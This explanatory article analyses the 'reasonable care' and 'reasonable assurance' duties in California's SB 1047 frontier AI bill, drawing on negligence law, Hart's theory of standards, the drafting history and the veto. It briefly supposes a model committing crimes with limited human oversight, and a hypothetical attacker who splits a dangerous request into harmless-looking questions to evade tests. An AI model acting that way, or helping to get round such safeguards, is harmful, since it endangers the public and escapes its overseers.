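# Duties of reasonable care in frontier AI bills and the objection that they are too vague

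## Standards, rules and the bill that began the dispute

A duty of reasonable care is a legal obligation to take the precautions that a reasonable person would take in the same position. Drivers, surgeons and factory owners all owe one. In 2024 the California Legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have imposed such a duty on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The bill was meant to prevent catastrophes, such as mass deaths from a weapon built with a model's help. Opponents objected that developers could not know in advance what the bill required of them. The bill's author replied that nobody could yet list all the right precautions, because the field was still changing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

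### Negligence in outline

Courts enforce duties of care mainly through negligence, the civil wrong of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. In a civil case the injured person sues, usually for money, and nobody goes to prison. The California Court of Appeal listed four elements of negligence in *Kaiser v. Sports Car Racing Association* (2015): duty, breach, causation and damage. For example, a driver looks down at a phone and hits a cyclist, who breaks a leg. The driver owed a duty of care to other people on the road and breached it by looking at the phone. The breach caused the collision, and the broken leg is the damage. The claim fails if any element is missing. If the driver texts for an hour but hits nobody, no one can sue for negligence, because the carelessness caused no damage. The cyclist's claim would also fail if the driver had kept a proper lookout and no careful driver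 could have stopped in time, because there would be no breach.

Under California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the plaintiff must prove that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The instruction leaves out duty because the judge decides whether one exists.

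Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause by a "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person. The section lists no specific precautions. An article in Lawfare, an online legal publication, points out that frontier developers already owe this general duty to everyone whom their activities foreseeably put at risk. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main legal basis for governing frontier models until regulation arrives, and notes that American courts have begun to hear the first large batch of suits about them. But because fear of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new dangers, he also wants regulation that applies before harm occurs.

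Reasonable care therefore already applied to AI before SB 1047. The bill would have changed when the duty had practical effect and who could enforce it. A negligence claim generally has to wait until somebody is hurt. The bill would have imposed duties on developers before training began and let a public official sue over an imminent threat as well as an injury.

### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule. The legislature fixes its content in advance, and a driver needs only a speedometer to obey it. "Drive carefully" is a standard. The driver, and later perhaps a court, decides what it requires in the circumstances, such as fog, worn tyres or a nearby school. The rule can't adjust to conditions, so its limit is too fast on ice and needlessly slow on an empty road at dawn. The standard can, but a driver who tries to be careful cannot be certain that a court will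 find they were careful enough.

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why law needs both rules and standards in "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*. He argued that rules work where one feature of an act nearly always outweighs everything else about it. His example is killing, which the law can forbid with a list of exceptions, such as self-defence, because so few circumstances change our view of it. Rules also work where the choice hardly matters so long as everyone makes the same one, such as which side of the road to drive on.

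Precautions against accidents vary enormously, and each imposes some burden. Hart observed that stopping, looking and listening at a crossing burdens a driver very little, unless a man is bleeding to death in the car. Legislators cannot weigh the burden against the risk of harm for every case in advance, so the law leaves people to do this themselves and lets courts correct them. Hart called this a "variable standard" and gave due care in negligence as its most famous example. He acknowledged that people have to conform to the standard before anyone has officially defined it, and may learn only afterwards that they fell short. Precedent reduces this problem over time, as cases accumulate and people can read what courts have accepted.

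Hart described another technique for the same problem, in which a legislature sets a general requirement, such as a "safe system" of work, and delegates the details to an agency that knows the industry. The legislature can also withhold penalties until the agency has written those details. SB 1047 used parts of both techniques.

### Open texture

Rules and standards differ only in degree, because even rules have doubtful edges. Hart first illustrated this in a 1958 article with a rule that no vehicle may enter the park, which has become the best-known hypothetical in the common law. An ordinary car is plainly a vehicle, and nobody litigates the point, but it is less clear whether the rule covers bicycles, roller skates and aeroplanes. Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart was arguing against the legal realists, American scholars who stressed how little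 legal rules settle. Hart thought that many of them had spent too long on hard appeal cases.

Now suppose a child arrives with an electric toy car. Whoever made the rule decided that quiet in the park was worth excluding cars and buses, but never considered whether it was worth taking away a child's pleasure in a toy. Dictionary definitions don't settle this, so somebody has to choose by asking whether the toy is enough like the plain case in the respects that matter.

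A general term such as "vehicle" has open texture when it clearly covers some cases, like the car, but leaves others, like the toy, undecided until someone judges them. The idea goes back to the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who held that all language necessarily has open texture, as Thornton recounts in *Closing In on Open Texture*. Hart traced its effect on law to two human limits: legislators do not know what combinations of facts the future will bring, and so they have not fully decided what they want. Both limits are severe for a legislature writing about AI models that nobody has trained yet.

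Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the 1958 exchange, doubted that wording alone settles even the clear cases. He imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but Fuller thought it far from plain that the rule against vehicles in the park should keep it out, and he concluded that nobody can apply a rule without knowing its purpose. If he was right, exact wording does not guarantee a certain result, and even a detailed checklist for AI developers would eventually face a case that its wording covers but its purpose may not. Schauer reads the disagreement as fundamentally about how formal a legal system should be. A strict court could exclude the truck on the wording alone, which would be silly but predictable.

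Ambiguity and generality are often mistaken for open texture. A word is ambiguous when it has two distinct meanings. In "No vehicles on the bank", "bank" might mean a riverside or the forecourt of a financial institution, and adding one word would make clear which. A word is general when it covers a wide range of things. SB 1047 defined "person" to include individuals, partnerships, joint ventures, business trusts and more, which is very broad but leaves little doubt about who is covered.

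"Reasonable care" is general but not seriously ambiguous, since lawyers agree on what the phrase means. The difficulty is its open texture. A developer that suspects its model could guide someone in making a nerve agent, and releases it without running any safety tests, has plainly not taken reasonable care. But one cannot tell from the phrase alone whether a developer that tested for six weeks should have tested for ten.

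### SB 1047 in outline

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Its sponsors (in California, the outside groups that promote a bill) were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied to "covered models", meaning those whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the operation thresholds each year, while the dollar thresholds would have changed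 only with inflation.

Wiener chose 10^26 because the largest models of early 2024 had probably used about a tenth as much computing power, and because President Biden's executive order on AI had the same threshold. The March draft also covered any model with similar performance on "commonly used" benchmarks. In their analysis for the April hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee asked who would decide which benchmarks those were. By June the legislature had replaced the benchmark test with the $100 million floor, so a rule rather than a standard now determined who had to comply.

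It did not do the same for the question of what they had to do. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down completely;
- write, follow and publish (with redactions) a safety and security protocol, which is the bill's name for a safety framework, a developer's written account of how it tests for and limits catastrophic risk;
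- take reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures against unreasonable risks of "critical harm", a defined class of catastrophes such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage of listed kinds.

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable such a harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. The developer then had to undergo yearly outside audits, submit a yearly statement of compliance from a senior officer, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill also protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were.

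Some of these duties are precise rules, such as the 72-hour time limit. The central ones are standards, which the bill made concrete in an unusual way. It required each developer to write its protocol objectively and in enough detail for a third party to check whether the developer had followed it. Developers would in effect have written their own rules, and a court could then have asked whether those rules were good enough.

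The Attorney General, the state's chief legal officer, would have enforced the bill through civil suits. If a violation caused death, bodily harm or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model at the $100 million floor, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders.

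The bill also made some use of Hart's delegation technique. California's Government Operations Agency, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, was to issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, including more specific requirements under the developers' duties. But developers only had to "consider" this guidance. Penalties could also apply to violations from 1 January 2026, while the first guidance was not due until 1 January 2027, so developers might have spent a year under the standard with no official account of what it involved.

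The legislature amended the bill ten times, according to the history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. In August Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout, among other concessions to critics. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 30 to 9.

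By then the bill was being debated nationally. Ghaffary (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing 'severe harm'* that OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed it. Elon Musk supported it, and the AI developer Anthropic cautiously backed it after Wiener adopted several of the company's amendments. The bill reached the governor on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September.

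### The veto message

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected above all to the bill's threshold, which covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill did not consider whether people would use a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it would impose stringent requirements on a large system even when it performed the most basic functions. He wanted regulation that was based on empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading and could adapt as they changed.

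Newsom did not give vagueness as a reason for his veto. His message does not mention reasonable care or suggest that developers would be unable to work out their obligations. It comes closest where he agrees with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe and says that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable". He mainly criticised the numerical threshold, the most rule-like provision in the bill. Opponents may well have complained to him about vagueness in private, and a veto message contains only the reasons a governor chooses to publish, but nobody can fairly cite this one as a finding that the duty was too vague. Newsom later convened a working group on frontier models, whose June 2025 report led to SB 53, a narrower bill centred on transparency.

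### Three complaints in one phrase

The vagueness objection had been on the record since April, when the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff described the draft's language on developers' obligations as "arguably overly vague". The staff wrote that reasonableness was a common test in tort law, but that it appeared in so many of the bill's definitions and requirements that people might struggle to interpret the bill as a whole. But "too vague" can refer to three separate complaints, and answering one may not answer the others.

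One objection is that the duty does not give fair notice. People must be able to find out what a law requires before the state punishes them for breaking it, and in the United States the Constitution guarantees this. It would be unfair to punish a developer that tried in good faith to comply but could not find out how. This concern was part of the reason the committee's staff asked for concrete benchmarks that would give developers "clear direction".

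A vague duty can give enforcers too much power. If almost any developer could be in breach, an Attorney General can choose whom to sue, and may choose for bad reasons. Telling developers clearly what the law requires does not by itself solve this. Every driver understands a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, but police can still abuse their power by stopping only the drivers they dislike.

Firms may spend heavily on lawyers, delay useful products or move elsewhere because they cannot predict how a court will rule, even if a duty is constitutional and an honest official can enforce it. An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce made this complaint about the March draft, writing that regulatory uncertainty would "inevitably discourage economic and technological innovation". This is a prediction about how companies behave, so constitutional case law cannot confirm or refute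 it.

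## "Reasonable assurance" and "reasonable care"

For the first six months, drafts of SB 1047 required developers to have "reasonable assurance", or good grounds for believing, that a model was safe. In August 2024, Wiener replaced this with "reasonable care", the ordinary duty from negligence law. A developer could meet one standard and fail the other.

### The wording from February to August

The bill that Wiener introduced in February and the California Senate Judiciary Committee heard in April centered on a "positive safety determination". Before training a model, developers had to determine whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that it would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A hazardous capability meant an ability to help cause a listed catastrophe that would be significantly harder to cause without the model. It counted even if it appeared only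 after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

A developer that made the determination had to certify it under penalty of perjury, and was then exempt from most of the bill's other duties. A developer that could not make it could still train the model, but had to secure it, be able to shut it down, write a safety and security protocol, and test the finished model to see whether the determination was then possible. The bill also excused honest mistakes, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff noted in their analysis of the March version. A developer that wrongly certified a model in good faith still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties.

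In April the determination was renamed a "limited duty exemption", as the deletions in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) show. The test stayed the same, but the new name better described what a developer gained by passing it.

The test itself changed on 5 June. That day's version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability. Since February, the bill had already required the protocol to give reasonable assurance that a developer who followed it would either avoid producing a dangerous model or have adequate safeguards. The June version added a partial definition, under which reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Developers therefore did not need to be certain, but the definition did not specify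 how confident they had to be.

Two weeks later the Assembly removed the exemption. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for the hearing on 18 June, gives the reasons. The staff found it confusing that developers had to assess a model that did not yet exist. They quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which called the arrangement a catch-22 because a developer could not test a model without training it, or train it without first making the determination. The Chamber had a point about judging untrained models, but the bill did not prevent training, since a developer could forgo the exemption and accept the full set of duties. The staff also argued, more convincingly, that because the bill assumed models above a certain size were inherently risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them altogether.

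The same amendments changed what had to be assured. The protocol now had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model that posed "an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". A model with a hazardous capability could never have qualified for the old exemption, however well its developer guarded it. Under the new wording, the size of the risk mattered, and safeguards could reduce the risk. The requirement remained in July, when the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) listed it among developers' duties before training.

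The last change came on 19 August, when the California Legislature replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Nathan Calvin explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He wrote that models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm. He added that reasonable care was the most common standard in existing tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence.

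### Evidence about the model and conduct of the developer

A developer has reasonable assurance when tests, arguments and experience justify confidence that the model does not pose an unreasonable risk. Reasonable assurance therefore concerns the state of the evidence, while reasonable care concerns what the developer did.

Reasonable care and reasonable assurance usually go together, because careful testing is how a developer gets evidence that its model is safe. But when the tests are poor, a developer can take care without gaining assurance. Suppose it pays biologists to spend months trying to get weapons advice out of a model, and they fail. If everyone in the field knows that such trials often miss abilities that users later discover, the developer may still lack grounds for confidence. A developer can also have good evidence that it did nothing to produce, if it skips its own tests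 and releases a model almost identical to one that several other companies have examined thoroughly.

The choice of phrase therefore affects who bears the consequences of scientific ignorance. A developer that cannot get the evidence has to wait under a duty of assurance, but under a duty of care it can go ahead once it has done everything a reasonable developer would do, and the public carries the remaining risk. The two duties can still lead to the same decision, because waiting is itself a precaution, and a reasonable developer might hold the model back if the possible harm is large enough and the tests are bad enough.

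Auditors work with both ideas. An auditor's report gives reasonable assurance that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement. Professional standards describe this as a high but not absolute level of assurance. The auditor checks samples of transactions, confirms balances with banks and tests the company's controls until the chance of a wrong opinion is acceptably low. If a fire has destroyed the records, the auditor cannot give a clean opinion, however diligent the work. Under the American standard in force in 2024, the later discovery of a misstatement did not in itself prove that the auditor had lacked reasonable assurance or failed to use due professional care.

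Federal securities law requires public companies to keep accounting controls that provide "reasonable assurances", which Congress has defined as the degree of assurance that would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs. This standard is hardly more exact than reasonable care, although the prudent official still judges the evidence rather than the effort that went into it.

Before a nuclear power reactor can operate, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must find reasonable assurance that it can run without endangering public health and safety. A federal appeals court held in *North Anna Environmental Coalition v. NRC* (1976) that this standard does not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961), the Supreme Court let the commission's predecessor permit construction of an experimental reactor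 while important safety questions were still open, because the agency would have to make a definitive safety finding before the reactor ran. SB 1047 similarly imposed some duties before training and others before release.

Auditors have detailed standards on how much evidence is enough. Reactor applicants have extensive technical regulations and an agency that approves or rejects their applications. AI developers lacked such help in 2024, and under SB 1047 no agency would have approved a model. Each developer would have had to judge for itself, from a one-line definition, whether its assurance was reasonable, and the Attorney General could later have disagreed.

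Even so, opponents often made the requirement sound stricter than it was. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a Brookings commentary, collects claims that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no use of a model could end in catastrophe. Researchers at Caltech called such confidence "virtually impossible", although the bill at the time expressly did not require certainty. Brookings thought this misreading had probably contributed to the removal of "reasonable assurance" from the bill.

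### One catastrophe under both wordings

Suppose a developer runs every known test on a model, finds nothing and releases it. Eight months later, a terrorist group uses the model to make a pathogen that kills thousands of people. Investigators learn that the group split its request into hundreds of harmless-looking questions, a tactic that no existing test had covered.

Under "reasonable assurance", a court would ask whether the evidence justified confidence when the developer went ahead. The deaths alone would not decide this, because the drafts did not require certainty and a developer with good evidence can still be unlucky. But the Attorney General could call experts to testify that the known tests were never good enough to support confidence in so capable a model. If the court believed them, the developer would probably lose because it should not have proceeded at all, even though nobody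 could have tested the model better.

Under "reasonable care", the same experts would help the defence. If nobody knew of a better test, a reasonable developer could not have run one. The Attorney General would have to show some other failure. For example, an employee might have suggested testing split-up requests and a manager refused to pay for it, or the developer could cheaply have released the model to a few vetted users first and watched what they did with it. Running every known test is strong evidence of care, but a careful developer sometimes has to devise a new one.

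Under the bill as it stood until June, a developer could not rely on an exemption if it had ignored reasonably foreseeable risks. A risk counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or a recognised standards or testing organisation, had already identified it. A trick that nobody had thought of would not have met that description. The Assembly removed this provision along with the exemption, and the final text had no equivalent.

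### The final duties and the ban on release

In the final version that the California Legislature passed, section 22603 set out the developer's duties. The protocol had to specify protections and procedures that, if they worked, would satisfy the duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It had to identify a testing procedure that took "reasonable care to evaluate" whether the model, or versions that others derived from it, posed such a risk. The developer could take safeguards into account in those tests, for instance by leaving the model's filters on. But the protocol also had to explain how the tests dealt with later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards. It had to describe the conditions for a full shutdown and the procedure for changing the protocol, and senior staff had to be responsible for ensuring that employees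 followed it.

Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess it, put safeguards in place, and take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, to the model.

Subdivision (c), by contrast, banned releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model will cause or materially enable a critical harm. The ban did not mention care or what the developer knew. The Assembly committee had deliberately made it blunt. An earlier draft had required developers to "refrain" from release, and the committee's staff, after consulting Merriam-Webster, worried that this arguably required developers only to try their best.

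Read literally, the ban kept part of what the August amendment removed elsewhere. The developer in the pathogen case took every known precaution, but if an unreasonable risk still existed, the release was unlawful. The neighbouring provisions support this reading, since the legislature wrote "reasonable care" into five of them but not into the ban.

A court might well have read the ban more leniently. Lawyers usually judge a risk by what a reasonable person could have known at the time, not by what happened next. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the amended bill, describes an unreasonable risk as one a reasonable person would not find reasonable. On that view, a developer that could not have discovered the danger would not have broken the ban.

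The ban also changed what the Attorney General would have had to prove. Under the assurance drafts, it was enough that the evidence was too thin to support confidence, but the ban required the Attorney General to show an unreasonable risk. That would have been hard to show if nobody knew whether a model was dangerous, unless the court decided that releasing a powerful model in such ignorance was itself an unreasonable risk. The wording had also narrowed since June. The committee's version covered a risk that a model "can" cause or enable a critical harm, while the final one covered a risk that it "will", which is narrower because a model may be capable of harm that nobody ever asks it to do.

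Another trace of the older approach survived in the yearly statement of compliance, which required a developer to assess the risk that its own protocol would be insufficient to prevent a critical harm. Even a developer that had done everything reasonable would have had to report any remaining doubts in writing to the Attorney General.

### Penalties only after harm or imminent danger

The August amendments changed enforcement more than the duty. Under the earlier drafts, the Attorney General could have sought a civil penalty for a breach that harmed nobody. The Assembly committee's June analysis described court orders, damages and forced shutdowns as limited to cases of harm or imminent danger, but listed the civil penalty separately, without that limit.

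The final text almost reversed this. A penalty for breaching the safety duties now required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it, no longer had such a written condition. Calvin explained that California law already limited them to wrongs that threaten irreparable injury, so they would still be hard to get.

Some accounts of the amendments overlooked injunctions and described limits on the Attorney General that are not in the final text. Brookings wrote that the Attorney General could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. An article on the campaign group Consumer Watchdog's website said the office could seek an injunction only after a catastrophe.

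Under the June text, a developer that released a powerful model without testing it risked a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, even if the release caused no harm. Under the final text, that developer risked a penalty only if the release amounted to an imminent threat, although the Attorney General could still have asked a judge to order it to run tests.

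This made the choice between assurance and care less important. Most penalty cases would have followed a disaster, when everyone knew what had gone wrong, and a developer with weak tests but no accident would never have faced one. The wording still mattered for the yearly audits. An auditor would have had to assess compliance with all of section 22603, including whether the developer had taken reasonable care, possibly years before any court had ruled on what that involved for a frontier model.

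Wiener made several other concessions at the same time. He removed the penalty of perjury, the bill's only criminal sanction. Perjury requires a statement that the speaker knows to be false, so a developer that honestly overrated its tests had never risked prison, but an executive who had to sign for the behaviour of an unpredictable system may still have worried. He dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state agency that would have reviewed developers' certificates, and moved its main tasks to the Government Operations Agency. Developers no longer had to specify their tests before training and instead had to record the tests they used before release. The bill also gained a list of factors for judging reasonable care, including the quality of the developer's protocol.

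### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic (2024) had asked for much of this in a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The company did not support the bill as written, but offered to do so if legislators made a long list of changes. Its main objection was that the state could sue for large penalties before any harm occurred, on the ground that a developer's tests did not provide reasonable assurance. Anthropic argued that this might suit a mature industry, but that finding the best ways to prevent AI catastrophes still required original research. It said that its own leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting its safety framework and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. It argued that a state agency that had never built a frontier model could easily demand the wrong precautions.

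Anthropic wanted the bill to rely on deterrence. Each developer would publish a protocol and be honest about following it, but the state would not dictate its contents. Before any harm, officials could act only against a developer that failed to write, publish or implement a protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, the quality of the protocol would help determine whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

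The letter also explained why a developer should be held responsible for a crime that someone else commits using its model. Anthropic wrote that if a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, courts would rightly not blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent it. But an AI developer can train its model to refuse. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

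The argument about immature science is good, but the proposal was also convenient for Anthropic. The company already had a framework, so publishing one would have taken it little effort, and the change removed the fines that a developer was most likely to face. Deterrence is also weakest against the largest harms, because the damages from a mass-casualty attack could exceed what a company could pay with everything it owns.

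Legislators accepted only part of the list. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) placed the amended bill halfway between its own version and the original. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain. He welcomed the link between a developer's liability and the quality of its protocol. He still worried, among other things, about the powers that officials and auditors would have before any harm occurred. Auditors would have to check compliance with language about "reasonable care", and the Attorney General could enforce the entire bill by injunction. He thought the "reasonable care" language was ambiguous enough to raise concerns, but he expected the burdens to be manageable if officials used their powers judiciously.

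### Weakening, clarification or window dressing

Brookings judged that replacing assurance with care probably meant "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment", because courts have centuries of precedent on reasonable care. It thought a more serious change was that the bill no longer penalized negligent practices before any harm occurred. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, thought the compromises weakened the bill's protections "somewhat", but still called it the best light-touch bill anyone was going to get.

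The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* presents the final duty as a clearer statement of the duty that developers already owe in tort, and Brookings largely agreed. The closer the duty came to what negligence law already required, the less the bill added. But the bill would still have added some requirements. Courts had not settled when a developer is responsible for a criminal's use of its model, and the bill would have required developers to guard against such use. It would also have required them to publish a protocol and hire an auditor, which negligence law does not.

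Some opponents thought the amendments had changed very little. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called them "window dressing". In a letter to the Speaker of the Assembly, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) credited the changes with "additional flexibility and clarity" but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". Neither "reasonable assurance" nor "reasonable care" could have satisfied anyone who objected to regulating models rather than their uses. But the amendments were not window dressing, because a developer that tested badly but hurt nobody would have risked a fine under the July draft and usually would not have under the final one.

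The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" alone mattered in fewer cases. It helped a developer that took every known precaution and still could not justify confidence in the result. But methods for testing what a model can do were so immature in 2024 that every developer the bill would have covered may have been in this position.

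## "Critical harm" and "unreasonable risk"

SB 1047's safety duties covered only catastrophes, which the bill called "critical harms" and defined in some detail. A developer whose model gave ruinous tax advice or libelled a politician might have faced an ordinary lawsuit, but would not have violated the bill. The bill required developers to keep the risk of a critical harm from being "unreasonable", but did not define that word.

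Under the final text from the California Legislature, the Attorney General could seek a penalty for a breach that caused a single death, even if no critical harm had occurred. Suppose a developer breached its duty to guard against mass casualties by neglecting its safeguards against chemical weapons, and as a result an attacker used the model to make a nerve agent that killed one person. The developer could have faced a penalty.

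### Weapons, cyberattacks and crimes by a model

The definition had three specific clauses and a catch-all. Each covered harm that a model "caused or materially enabled".

The weapons clause applied when somebody made or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and mass casualties followed. It had no dollar threshold, so it would not have covered a radiological bomb that killed nobody but made a city centre unusable for years, whatever the clean-up cost.

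The cyberattack clause covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. The model had to carry out the attack itself or give "precise instructions" for it, and damage from a series of attacks was added together. Critical infrastructure meant systems whose loss would have a "debilitating effect" on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. A water plant clearly qualifies, but a company that runs payrolls for half the state's restaurants might not. "Precise instructions" also has borderline cases, because much of what a hacker would ask for falls between a general account of how ransomware works, which is not precise, and working code for a particular plant's pumps, which is.

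The third clause covered conduct by the model itself that would be a crime if a human did it. It had the same threshold of mass casualties or $500 million, and applied when a model acted with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The crime had to be one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, which excluded ordinary carelessness. Courts would have had the awkward task of deciding what a human who behaved like the model would have been thinking, because intent and recklessness are states of a human mind. Moving money out of an account, for example, may be theft or a mistake, depending on what the person had in mind.

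The only number here is $500 million, which would have risen with inflation from 2026. The bill never defined "mass casualties", although the weapons clause depended entirely on that term. In ordinary use, casualties include the injured as well as the dead. Emergency services often call an event a mass casualty incident when it injures more people than local crews can handle, which might mean ten people in a mountain county and a hundred in Los Angeles. Congress has defined "mass killings", for another purpose, as three or more killings in a single incident.

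The $500 million figure gives a rough guide to how many deaths would have qualified. In 2023 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at about $13.2 million, and at that rate $500 million corresponds to about 38 deaths. No court would have had to reason this way, and a prosecutor could have argued that a dozen deaths were enough, or a defence lawyer that several hundred were needed. The number would not have mattered for the disasters that the bill's supporters feared most, such as an engineered pandemic.

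### Other harms of comparable severity

The catch-all clause covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" that were "of comparable severity" to the listed ones. Courts have a standard rule for reading such clauses, *ejusdem generis* (Latin for "of the same kind"), which limits general words that follow a list to things that resemble the items on it.

In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court considered a federal law against taking stolen motor vehicles across state lines. The law listed automobiles, trucks, wagons and motorcycles, and then "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". The case concerned a stolen aeroplane, which is self-propelled and does not run on rails. But the vehicles named in the list all travel on land, and the Court held that the law did not cover aircraft.

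California's courts also ask what the listed items have in common and whether the new case shares it. SB 1047 named severity as the common feature. But the listed harms are also similar in kind, since each involves a weapon, an attack or a crime, and the bill did not specify whether a court should require that similarity too.

Suppose a model helps someone design a truck bomb that kills 200 people. The weapons clause does not cover conventional explosives, but the bombing matches the listed harms in severity and kind, so the catch-all would almost certainly apply. Suppose instead that trading software built on a model sets off a stock market crash, and nobody has committed a crime. The losses are enormous, but the crash involves no weapon or attack and is hard to call a harm to "public safety and security", so a court would probably have excluded it from the catch-all.

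The radiological bomb that kills nobody is a harder case. It is a weapon, and losing a city centre is surely as severe as $500 million of damage. But the legislature put a dollar figure in the cyberattack and crime clauses and not in the weapons clause, and a defence lawyer would say that the catch-all cannot add what the legislature left out. The argument is stronger for an attack in which a hacker uses a model to do $600 million of damage to a clothing retailer. If the catch-all covered that attack, the words "critical infrastructure" would have had almost no purpose.

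The catch-all was thus narrower than opponents might have feared, but it was the least precise part of the definition. The Supreme Court has struck down some catch-all clauses in criminal and immigration statutes as too vague. If legislators leave out such a clause, however, the first AI catastrophe may be of a kind the law doesn't list.

### "Caused or materially enabled"

A model causes a harm when it acts by itself, for example by shutting down a power grid, and enables a harm when it helps a person cause one. The bill required this help to be material but did not define the word, which lawyers usually take to mean large enough to matter.

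Calvin explained what it means to materially enable harm by comparing what happened with what the attacker could have done without the developer's model. If the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, and the developer's model was no help, the developer did not materially enable the harm.

This comparison is easy when the model had no effect on the harm, or when the harm could not have happened without it. But suppose a trained chemist who would have needed eighteen months to make a nerve agent alone does it in twelve with a model's advice. Without the model, the attack would still have happened, six months later. A California court would probably have borrowed from negligence law, where the defendant's conduct must be a "substantial factor" in the harm. The standard jury instructions say that a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial. Saving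 an expert six months of work probably meets that test, but correcting the grammar in the chemist's order for glassware does not.

The definition then excluded three kinds of harm:

- harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere;
- harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the software's ability to do the harm;
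- harm that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model did not cause or materially enable.

The exclusion for public information covered only information that a model gave people. It would not have applied if a model broke into a power company by itself, even if the method was in a textbook. The exclusion also counted any source "other than a covered model", including smaller AI models below the bill's thresholds. If a small free model would readily give an ordinary person the same information, the developer of the large model could have relied on the exclusion.

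The exclusion based on the developer's own acts resembled the opening test but applied to the developer's conduct rather than to the model. The listed acts included storage, so a developer could have been responsible for what thieves did with a model they stole from its servers, but only if it had broken one of its duties, such as the duty to have reasonable protections against theft.

### When a risk is unreasonable

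Courts have asked for generations whether a risk is unreasonable. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, defines a risk as unreasonable when it outweighs the usefulness of the act or of the particular way of doing it. The size of a risk depends on how likely and how bad the harm would be, and courts also weigh the burden of reducing it. A catastrophic risk can therefore be reasonable. We build large dams, for example, even though each has some chance of killing thousands of people.

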